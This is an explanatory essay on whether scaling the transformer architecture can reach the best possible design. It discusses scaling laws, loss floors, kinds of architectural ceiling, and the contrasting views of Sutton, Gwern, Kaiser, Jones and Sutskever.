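# Whether scaling a fixed neural architecture can reach the best achievable design

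## What an architecture's ceiling would be

A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of its computation, which specifies its layers, what each one does to its input, and how they connect. The network's size, training data and training method are separate choices. Nearly all leading AI systems use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation, or a close descendant of it. Since then, the systems have improved mainly because developers trained bigger ones with more data, more computing power ("compute") and better methods. It is an open question whether this can continue up to the best performance that any design could give. The transformer might instead have a lower ceiling, which developers could exceed only by changing the design, not by further scaling or retraining. People who argue about this often mean different things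 by "transformer" and "ceiling".

### The transformer in outline

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging four to five characters in English. It turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, whose length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, and the number of blocks is the model's depth. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. For each token, the attention layer computes how relevant every earlier token is, then adds a blend of the earlier tokens' vectors to that token's vector, in proportion to their relevance. The feed-forward layer then transforms each vector separately, so information moves between tokens only in attention. After the last block, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next. The adjustable numbers used in these steps are the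 model's weights, or parameters. Training changes them a little at a time to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the training text.

In the simplest case, developers scale a transformer by adding blocks and making them wider. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), the study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, lists one transformer with 73 million parameters, 10 blocks and a width of 640, and another with 6.8 billion parameters, 40 blocks and a width of 3,584. In both, the feed-forward layer is four times as wide as the vectors it works on, and every block performs the same operations in the same order.

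### Strict and loose senses of "fixed"

That is a fixed architecture in the strict sense, since only the size and number of its blocks change. Developers of recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have rarely limited themselves to those changes. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten releases from early 2026, including GLM-5 from the Chinese company z.AI. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, GLM-4.7. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small, parallel feed-forward networks called experts. Most of the growth came from raising the number of experts from 160 to 256 and widening the layers. But z.AI also cut the depth from 92 layers to 78 and switched to more efficient forms of attention, which raises the question of whether GLM-5 is a scaled-up transformer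 or a new design.

Other changes go further. Hybrid models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size running summary from token to token without accessing earlier tokens directly. Looped transformers apply the same block of layers several times in one pass. All of these are still transformers in the loose sense. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* says that every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 shares one basic design, the mixture-of-experts transformer. Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026) has 93 diagrams of LLM architectures.

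Whether the transformer has a ceiling can depend on how strictly "transformer" is defined. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, assuming a standard conjecture about complexity classes, that a hybrid can evaluate some pieces of code that a pure transformer cannot. Anyone who uses the strict definition will say that the transformer had a ceiling and another design got past it, while anyone who counts the hybrid as a transformer will say that the family passed this limit by changing a layer type.

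Adding layers during training is another borderline case. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) treats an architecture as "a family of models indexed by compute", in effect a rule for which network to train at each compute budget. Some of the paper's models start shallow and gain layers partway through training, and under this definition the growth schedule is part of the architecture. If architecture means only the plan of the network's computation, the schedule belongs to the recipe, which is everything else a developer chooses: data, training objective, optimizer, numerical precision, and how size and data grow with the budget.

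### The scaling law

Researchers usually judge a language model in training by its loss. For each token of a test text they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Lower is better. As compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve that a simple formula fits well:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−γ)

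Here C is the training compute, assuming the developer splits it optimally between model size and data. E is the floor, the loss at which the curve levels off as C grows without limit, and L − E is the reducible loss. The exponent γ sets how fast the loss approaches the floor. A is the coefficient, and a design with a smaller A but the same E and γ saves the same fraction of compute at every scale.

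Suppose a developer wants to halve the reducible loss and multiplies the compute by k. Then k^(−γ) must equal one half, so k = 2^(1/γ). Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a version of the law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

When compute is split optimally between N and D, the two exponents combine into γ = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much compute. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue from theory that the exponent is exactly 1/6, which would mean 64 times as much compute.

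Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The fitted formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor and 0.25 is reducible. A hundred times the compute would lower the total only to roughly 1.81, but small reductions near the floor may matter more than their size suggests. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to generate images and then retrained them to classify images. Larger models kept getting better at classification even at sizes where the loss on generating images had nearly flattened out.

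### What the floor is made of

Part of the floor comes from the data, so no design can remove it. After "the capital of France is" the next token is close to certain, while after "my favourite colour is" several are plausible, and no predictor can do better than give each its true probability. The loss that remains even then is the entropy of the data, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes as a property of the true data distribution and not of the model.

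Any loss beyond the entropy measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The floor is therefore E = H + b, where H is the entropy of the data and b is the mismatch that an architecture would still have at infinite size and with infinite data. Only b would be a limit of the design. Researchers commonly read E as an estimate of H alone, which assumes that b is zero. Henighan and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that an infinitely large transformer can model the data exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise call E the "entropy of natural text". In their formula, the error due to limited model size shrinks to zero as N grows, so any part of it that did not shrink would be included in E, and fitting the formula could not separate it from entropy.

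The same bound applies to tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that no model, whatever its architecture or scale, can reduce uncertainty about the right output further than the input allows. A fully specified proof or program has no such limit, because the input determines what counts as correct. A factual question may lack context that a document search could supply. Creative writing always leaves some uncertainty, because readers judge it differently. So a writing benchmark may itself cause all models to level off at a middling score.

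H is less constant than the formula suggests, because it depends on how much earlier text the predictor has. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four language models to measure how predictable English is after contexts of different lengths. Web text was still becoming more predictable at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, although poetry did seem to reach a plateau. A design that can use a longer context therefore has a lower minimum loss, and H is the same for all designs only if they get the same context.

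No one can observe the floor directly, either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638, so about 7% of that loss would be left to remove. But the estimated floor depends on the formula used. According to *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used implies a substantial floor, while another form, Farseer, allows a floor at or near zero. Comparing the floors of two designs is harder still. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fits scaling laws to models for text and images, with and without a separate network that processes the images first. It uses one shared floor for both designs, because separately fitted floors can absorb differences within the measured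 range without showing that the designs have different limits. Different fitted values of E for two designs are therefore weak evidence of a ceiling.

### Three kinds of ceiling

"The transformer has a ceiling" can mean that it has an expressive ceiling, so there are tasks it cannot compute with any setting of its weights. Mathematicians can look for such a ceiling without training anything. The claim can also mean that the transformer has an asymptotic ceiling, where b is above zero and the loss levels off higher than another design's would. Or it can mean only that there is a practical efficiency ceiling, where the loss falls so slowly that reaching the best result would take a budget nobody can afford. With γ at 0.15, removing nine tenths of the reducible loss takes more than four million times the compute. Enough scaling would pass this third limit, so it is not strictly a ceiling, but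 that distinction may not matter to a company planning its next model.

An expressive ceiling need not produce an asymptotic one, and Merrill and colleagues show why with a simplified model of learning. They treat language as a very large number of separate small tasks, some common and most rare. An architecture can express a fraction 1 − ε of them. A token that calls on a task the network has not learned costs a loss of L₀. Learning the task lowers this loss by Δ if the architecture can express it, and by Δ′, which is no larger than Δ, if it cannot. With unlimited size and data the loss ends up at

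L₀ − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′

If Δ′ is smaller than Δ, every task the network cannot express leaves some loss that never goes away, so the loss floor rises. But a network with no compact procedure for a task may still be able to store a large lookup table covering the common inputs. Δ′ can then equal Δ, in which case the floor stays where it was and the expressive ceiling appears in the loss curve only as a need for more parameters and data.

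In scaling experiments with models of up to about a billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues found no clear evidence that architecture changes the lowest loss that scaling can approach. The version of their theoretical model with a lookup table fitted the results better, though they note that more precise estimates could change this. The theoretical model is deliberately simplified and concerns average loss. A lookup table for common inputs still fails on unusual ones, such as a very long program, but these are too rare in ordinary text to affect the average much. A transformer could therefore match the best possible loss to several decimal places and still be unable to do a task that people want it to do.

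### Best at what, and for how much

An architecture has a ceiling only relative to a better design, and the best achievable design is undefined without specific tasks, data and a budget. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learning method averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems, a result called the no-free-lunch theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this limit does not apply to real problems, because nearly all of the theorem's problems are patternless noise, while real data share much structure that one design can exploit.

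Even on real text, though, the ranking of designs changes with the data supply and the budget. Chen and colleagues tested how many times a looped transformer should run its central block. With a steady supply of fresh text, the best number was between one and two at every budget they tried. When they limited training to 100 million tokens, repeated ten times, the best number rose with compute from about one to about seven. Merrill and colleagues found that a purely recurrent network had the lowest estimated loss at small sizes, but the hybrid had a lower estimated loss than the recurrent network at medium and large sizes.

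### Two landscapes

Another way to fall short is to stop searching too early. A search landscape consists of a set of candidate solutions, a score for each, and a rule for which candidates are one step apart. A local optimum is a candidate that no single step improves, though a better one may exist farther away, like the top of a foothill near a higher mountain.

Two such landscapes come up in arguments about the transformer, and people sometimes confuse them. In the landscape of weights, the architecture is fixed, each candidate is a setting of its parameters, and a step is a small change to those parameters. If training got stuck here, the model would perform worse than its architecture allows, and a better optimizer might fix it. In the landscape of architectures, each candidate is a whole design, and its score is its performance after training. The research field might be stuck in this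 landscape, having spent years refining one design when a better one was several changes away.

Scoring an architecture takes at least one training run, and the score is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues made a small change to a standard transformer that helped more as compute grew. When they reused the standard model's training settings without retuning them, that growing advantage disappeared.

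Whether the transformer is at a local optimum also depends on what counts as a step. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in an existing transformer with recurrent ones and reached the same loss with fewer training tokens. If that swap is one step, the original was not at a local optimum. But someone first had to invent a recurrent layer that trains efficiently on modern chips and find a good proportion of the two layer types. If each of those counts as a separate step, the original may well have been at a local optimum.

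## The view that scaling the transformer is enough

People who hold this view expect transformers to keep improving, with more compute, more data and better training, until they are about as good as any design could be. They think the transformer is good enough for scale to make up for its shortcomings, though few of them consider it ideal. Their case draws on an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and another by the pseudonymous writer Gwern.

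### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. During a single research project, the available compute hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge of the problem. Over a longer period, compute grows so much that methods able to use more of it perform better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

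Supporters of this view still find new examples. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, and reported that it controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most systems built for robotics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, in the newsletter TheZvi, quotes Anthropic's Alex Albert as saying that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too".

"The Bitter Lesson" favours scalable methods over hand-built knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that any one scalable method will never be replaced. In Sutton's own example of speech recognition, deep learning replaced the statistical models that had won in the 1970s, and another method could replace the transformer in the same way.

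In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people cite his essay as a reason to scale up language models. Sutton was not sure that language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text, and the supply of text is limited. He expects systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions to overtake them, in which case the bitter lesson would count against language models. Patel objected that developers could start with a language model and then train it on experience, as they had already done for mathematics. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves.

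Most of this concerns what a system learns from, which is part of the recipe. A transformer could learn from experience too. Patel summarizes Sutton as making a stronger claim, that language models can't learn on the job, so continual learning will require a new architecture however far they scale.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, a year after Sutton's essay, when OpenAI had just announced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. Gwern took this as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. On this view, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest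 way to do well on all the data. He attributed to DeepMind a weaker version, in which scale matters but researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of intelligence.

Gwern explained why predicting text should produce intelligence by describing what a model must learn as its loss falls. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7 on the same task, and improvements near that level are tiny but important. Always picking the right pronoun, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the difference. Gwern concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

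A network might lower its loss by memorising examples instead of learning general procedures. Gwern replied that memorising helps only up to a point. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so at first it stores them. The Internet contains far more arithmetic than that, and with enough data the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict it. This is a conjecture about what training does, and Gwern's evidence for it was mainly that GPT-3 could do things GPT-2 could not.

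Even if the conjecture is right, it shows only that a model with a low enough loss would have to be very capable, not that a transformer can reach that loss. One of the doubts Gwern listed was that abstraction might need an entirely different architecture, in which case existing models would level off at poor performance. He set the doubt aside because GPT-3's loss was still falling at the expected rate. He used the formula 2.57 · C^(−0.048), with C in petaflop/s-days (about 8.6 × 10^19 operations each), to project a loss of about 1.24 at a thousand times GPT-3's compute. That formula has no floor term, so its loss falls toward zero as compute grows, and it gives no evidence about where a floor might be. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of 1.69, but they used different text and different tokens, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

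Gwern did not think the transformer was essential either. He wrote that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that the transformer's advantage seemed to be mostly efficiency.

### Ceilings that models passed

The most common argument for the view today is that predictions of diminishing gains from scaling have failed. Gwern made one of these predictions. Judging from several earlier models, he thought the scaling curves had started to bend, and that by about 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its curve showed no noticeable change. In a follow-up essay in May 2022, Gwern wrote that "the curves have not bent".

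A LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, predicted that models larger than GPT-3 would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and little would come of it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted this. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

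Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The evaluation group METR measures the task length in the last row as the time a skilled person would need for a task that AI completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
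|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026, pending formal validation |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |

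Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks. One of his mistakes, reading scores on a linear scale, bears on how people recognise a plateau. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% looks like almost nothing. But if scores grow by a constant factor, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and a model that seems stuck near zero may be improving as fast as one with higher scores.

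These results rule out a ceiling below the level models have now reached on the abilities tested. They are weaker evidence about whether models can progress much beyond that level. A forecaster who put the ceiling too low may still have been right that there is one, and a benchmark on which models score 94% has little room left to show further progress or a halt. Mathematics and programming are also unusually easy to train on, because a computer can often check the answers.

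### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, scaling appeared for a while to have reached the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was about ten times larger than the model behind the original ChatGPT and clearly better. Observers expected another such jump, but several news organisations reported that it was not happening. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* collected the reports. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that the field was now back in an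 age of discovery. The article suggested that the laboratories would probably continue to be disappointed as they scaled up transformers.

Progress sped up instead, and much of the gain came from two changes in how developers trained and used the models. With reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to correct answers. The model also writes a chain of thought, intermediate text that it reads before answering, and developers can let it write for longer on harder problems. Todd counts four drivers of progress: pretraining (the initial training on next-token prediction), reinforcement learning, extra computation at answer time, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. In October 2026 he judged that all four were still working. His early forecasts had been too low largely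 because he wrongly expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 rate.

Whether this helps the scaling view depends on what its holders expected to scale. In late 2024, anyone who thought larger pretraining runs alone would be enough had reason to be disappointed. Understanding AI had suggested in December 2023 that progress might require significant changes to help models reason about abstract concepts. The significant change that came was in the training recipe. OpenAI got models to reason at length without abandoning the transformer, so the slowdown did not mean the architecture had reached its limit.

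More recent statements are ambiguous in the same way. In March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a Morgan Stanley event, "We don't see a wall." In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach takes him to be referring to reinforcement learning and computation at answer time, not to pretraining ever larger models.

### Running a better design inside a transformer

Past progress can show only that scaling has not hit a ceiling so far, but some supporters argue on theoretical grounds that there can't be one. When a transformer writes a chain of thought, each token it produces becomes part of the text it reads next, so the text can serve as working memory. Any program, including one that runs a better neural network, is a series of simple steps. If the transformer can read a written record of the program's current state, carry out one step and write down the new state,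 it can repeat this to run the whole program and reach the same answer as the better network. Theorists have proved that suitably constructed transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

For this to remove the ceiling in practice, the transformer has to have the program in its weights or its input. It also has to carry out each step without error and have room to write and reread as much text as the program requires. Someone has to pay for the computation that the extra steps use.

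The computation a transformer would need to simulate a better design is a severe problem on its own. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce a token, so a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters, performs about 140 billion. Suppose the better design is a much smaller network, with one billion parameters, which needs about two billion operations to predict a token. If the transformer writes one token for each of those operations, it must write two billion tokens to make one prediction. At 100 tokens a second, that takes about 230 days and uses 140 billion times as many operations as running the small network directly. A clever encoding could fit more work into each token, but it would have to close a gap of eleven orders of magnitude. Gwern raised a similar worry about universal algorithms, some of which solve every problem in theory but have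 constant factors so large that they would need computers bigger than the universe.

Errors also add up. A transformer that gets one step in a million wrong would make about 2,000 mistakes in two billion steps. It could check its work, but that would take even more steps.

In the proofs, a mathematician chooses the weights, but in practice training has to find them. Very little human text contains step-by-step records of a neural network's arithmetic, so a model gains little from learning to produce them. If nobody has yet invented the better design, the model would also have to discover it.

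Developers could avoid nearly all of the overhead by letting the transformer write the better design as ordinary code and run it on a computer. But a different network would then be doing the computing, so developers would still have to change architectures to get the benefit, even if a transformer had invented the new one.

The emulation argument rules out one kind of limit, on what a transformer can compute given unlimited working text and the right weights. It does not apply to the loss curves in scaling laws, because there the model has to predict each token without writing any working text first.

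### Taking over rivals' parts

Supporters also argue that if part of a rival architecture works, developers will build that part into the transformer. The transformer's layout makes this easy because a developer can swap one kind of layer for another as long as the new one works with vectors of the same width.

The two main changes in the leading open-weight models of 2026 both fit this description. One is the mixture of experts, an idea much older than the transformer. It lets developers of models such as GLM-5 add parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token.

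The other change is linear attention, the recurrent method in hybrids such as Qwen3.5. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes about five billion comparisons per layer. A linear-attention layer instead keeps a running summary of earlier tokens in a table of numbers, S. In the simplest version, the layer computes three vectors for each token, a key k, a value v and a query q. It updates the table by S ← S + v·kᵀ and then reads out S·q. The same text takes 100,000 updates. Recurrence, the method the transformer displaced, still has its old weakness. A table of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long text, so hybrids retain some ordinary attention layers, which can look up earlier tokens exactly.

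Dubach expects the transformer to survive as one component in a larger stack. He also thinks developers choose which changes to adopt based on cost, so a design that scored twice as well on benchmarks but ran three times worse in use would lose to one that suits the hardware. If he is right, hybrids may have spread only because the original design became too expensive to run on long texts, and their spread doesn't show that it had stopped improving.

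Critics who define the transformer strictly will count each such replacement as a change of architecture, and so as evidence for their view. But if people call every successful rival a transformer once developers adopt its parts, no result could count against the claim that transformers are enough. To make the claim testable, its holders would have to say in advance which replacements are allowed. They might allow any change that does the same computation with fewer resources and exclude changes that let the network compute something new. Hybrids would then probably count as a new architecture, because Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can evaluate some code that a pure transformer cannot.

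Some rival designs would also be hard to build into the transformer. Sutton, for example, wants systems that keep learning while they act, which takes more than adding a new kind of layer to a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

All the evidence on absorption comes from open-weight models, because the companies with the strongest systems keep their designs secret. Claude Fable 5 led nearly every benchmark when Anthropic released it in June 2026, but The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* called explanations of what set its class of models apart technically "mostly guesswork". Dan Shipper, whose company Every had early access, reported that Anthropic staff had told him there was nothing special about the architecture. The model also had a wide lead on a test of factual knowledge, and among open-weight models, larger ones usually score higher on such tests. Both clues fit the scaling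 view, but "nothing special" could describe either a plain transformer or the kind of hybrid many companies now build, and the dispute is about that difference. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the progress since 2024 happened with the architecture held fixed.

### Kaiser's slope standard

Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, is a cautious supporter. Effron, in *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, says Kaiser believes deeply in how far the current approach has come but is still unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do. In May 2026 Kaiser joined Llion Jones, Mathias Lechner and Adrian Kosowski to debate whether the transformer still deserves its place. Pathway, a company with a rival design, staged the event. The Neuron's *What the Transformer vs. Post-Transformer debate revealed about AI's next architecture* (2026) covered it as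 an argument about which tests should decide the matter. Under Kaiser's test, a rival may start out far slower than the transformer but must show a better slope.

In a scaling law, the exponent γ sets the slope, and a design that starts slowly has a worse coefficient. Suppose two designs have the same loss floor, but at some starting budget the rival needs ten times the transformer's compute to reach the same loss. If their exponents are equal, the rival will never catch up. If the transformer's exponent is 0.15 and the rival's is 0.20, the rival matches the transformer's loss once both budgets have grown 10,000-fold. If the rival's exponent is only 0.17, both budgets would have to grow about 300 million-fold, which no company could afford. A rival with a slightly better slope could therefore pass Kaiser's test in a series of small training runs and still never be worth building.

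## The view that the transformer is a local optimum

Llion Jones, another of the transformer's inventors, was one of Kaiser's opponents in the May 2026 debate. He thinks a much better architecture may exist and that researchers aren't looking far enough from the current one to find it. In the podcast interview *I Invented the Transformer. Now I'm Replacing It* (2025), he worried that the field was "stuck in this local minimum". (Researchers often picture a model's loss as height, with the best design at the lowest point.) Others, such as Ilya Sutskever, think the field is stuck on a whole way of building and training models, of which the transformer is only one part.

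### What happened to recurrent networks

Jones's main evidence is the fate of the transformer's predecessor. Before 2017, researchers kept rearranging the same recurrent networks, moving a gate or adding a connection, and a publishable paper might lower the loss from 1.25 bits per character to 1.24. Soon after the transformer appeared, Jones's team trained a very deep one to predict text and got about 1.1. Colleagues came to his desk to suggest, politely, that he had mixed up his units. (The other common unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits, so 1.1 nats would have been an unremarkable 1.6 bits.)

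The improvement was about as large as the gains from fourteen of those papers combined, and it made most of them irrelevant. Jones thinks researchers now publishing small changes to the transformer, such as moving its normalization layers, may be wasting their time in the same way. In his TED talk, included in full in TED Talks Daily's *How competition is stifling AI breakthroughs* (2026), he said the field had needed a longer conceptual leap, "to throw away recurrence completely".

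This is good evidence that a field can spend years refining one design while a better one is within reach. It is less clear how much the change of architecture contributed, because Jones's team also made its network very deep, and some of the gain may have come from depth. Qwen3.5 and other hybrids now use recurrence again in most of their layers, so some of the work on recurrent networks was evidently worth doing.

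### Why a better design might go unnoticed

Jones blames money and success for the lack of exploration. He said in the talk that anyone doing standard AI research has to assume three or four other groups are working on something very similar. Researchers rush to publish first, and those with a strange idea that might fail are tempted to pick a mediocre one that reviewers will accept. He argues that the transformer's success makes this worse. VentureBeat's report on the talk quotes him as saying that "if the current technology was worse, more people would be looking for better".

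Jones also thinks that researchers have already found architectures that work better than transformers, but not by enough to make companies switch. Companies know how to train, fine-tune and run transformers and have the software to do it, so a rival would have to be "obviously crushingly better". Otherwise, Jones says, OpenAI makes its transformer ten times bigger and beats the rival. With the exponent of about 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss, so a new design would need an advantage that large to match the larger transformer. The comparison is unfair because the rival might also improve with ten times the compute, but a company choosing what to build next year may not wait to find out.

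Jones expects something better partly because models are so uneven. A model may solve a PhD-level problem and then write something obviously wrong in the next sentence, and he suspects that this reflects a fundamental flaw in the architecture. He thinks today's networks can learn almost anything with enough data and compute, but represent it in an unnatural way. His favourite example comes from an obscure paper on a type of layer that uses matrix exponentials, in which networks had to separate two sets of points arranged in a spiral. A conventional network classified the points correctly by piecing together many short straight boundaries, while one with the new layer drew a spiral. Both did well on the test, but only the second had learned something like the rule behind the points, which might help it with points farther out. These networks were tiny, though, and a spiral may simply suit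 that layer, so the example doesn't show that a similar change would help with language.

Jones does not predict that transformers will stop improving. MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he denied having become "anti-Transformer" and said the current research still had enormous value. He also gave an example that favours the scaling view. His Tokyo company, Sakana AI, had tried to get AI to carry out research from start to finish, and it failed until the next generation of language models came out, when it suddenly became possible. He said a breakthrough would offer a way to get to the same destination "far more efficiently", which could be true even if there is no limit to how far transformers can improve.

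Sakana AI has tried an alternative to the transformer, the Continuous Thought Machine, which represents information through the synchronization between its artificial neurons, as the brain may do. Jones gave the employee who proposed it a week to explore the idea. He says the network turned out to be unusually well calibrated, so when it gave an 80% probability that a picture showed a cat, it was right 80% of the time. Good calibration is useful, but it falls far short of the crushing advantage Jones says a successor needs.

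### Sutskever's complaint

Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a broader criticism in November 2025. In the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first.

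Ilya Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he clarified his position on X days later, saying that scaling will keep bringing improvements and progress won't stall, but "something important" will still be missing. The two statements are compatible. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a hundredfold increase in compute would halve the reducible loss. That is a real gain, but it may leave a model with the same kinds of weakness.

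Sutskever criticizes the whole recipe, not just attention layers. He suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness. He also thinks training is inefficient because models often learn nothing from a long attempt at a problem until it is over. A value function, which estimates partway through how well an attempt is going, would let them learn sooner. But he expects it only to save compute, because developers could get the same results more slowly without one. Developers could make these changes and keep the transformer. Sutskever believes some deeper principle explains why people learn so well, but he declined to describe it, so outsiders can't tell whether it would require a new architecture.

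He described a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Such loops may still happen, but the example is dated. Todd reports that by April 2026 models were completing 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. His main point to Patel is harder to check against results like these. Patel took it for granted that models were already better than the average person at mathematics and coding, and the two men were discussing how much practice it takes to reach that level, which a score of 94% on FrontierMath doesn't measure.

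### Learning from less data

People are the main evidence that a more efficient learner is possible. Chinchilla's training text had 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 110 million by age 15, roughly 9,000 times fewer. The exact daily figure hardly matters, because a child would have to hear more than 2,000 words every second, day and night, to reach a trillion by that age.

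Jones estimates that a 16-year-old learns to drive with perhaps a millionth of the data that self-driving cars need, and says that a teenager who learned in California can then drive in Paris. According to Sutskever, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, observed that about ten hours of practice are enough. Sutskever calls people's ability to learn this way "a proof that it can be done".

The ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference, because a model that has read a trillion words knows far more facts than any teenager, and nobody could learn all those facts from 110 million words. Sutskever says a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply.

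A common reply is that evolution did part of the learning before the child was born. Sutskever largely accepts this for sight, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years. This weakens the driving example. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. But evolution had no time to prepare people for algebra or programming, and they learn those quickly too. He takes this as a sign that people may just have "better machine learning, period".

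The human genome also limits how much knowledge a child could inherit. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The genome is far too small to hold as many facts as a large model, so a child more plausibly inherits a good way of learning. If so, evolution supports the case that a better design exists. But evolution needed an enormous number of lifetimes, so finding such a design may take a long time.

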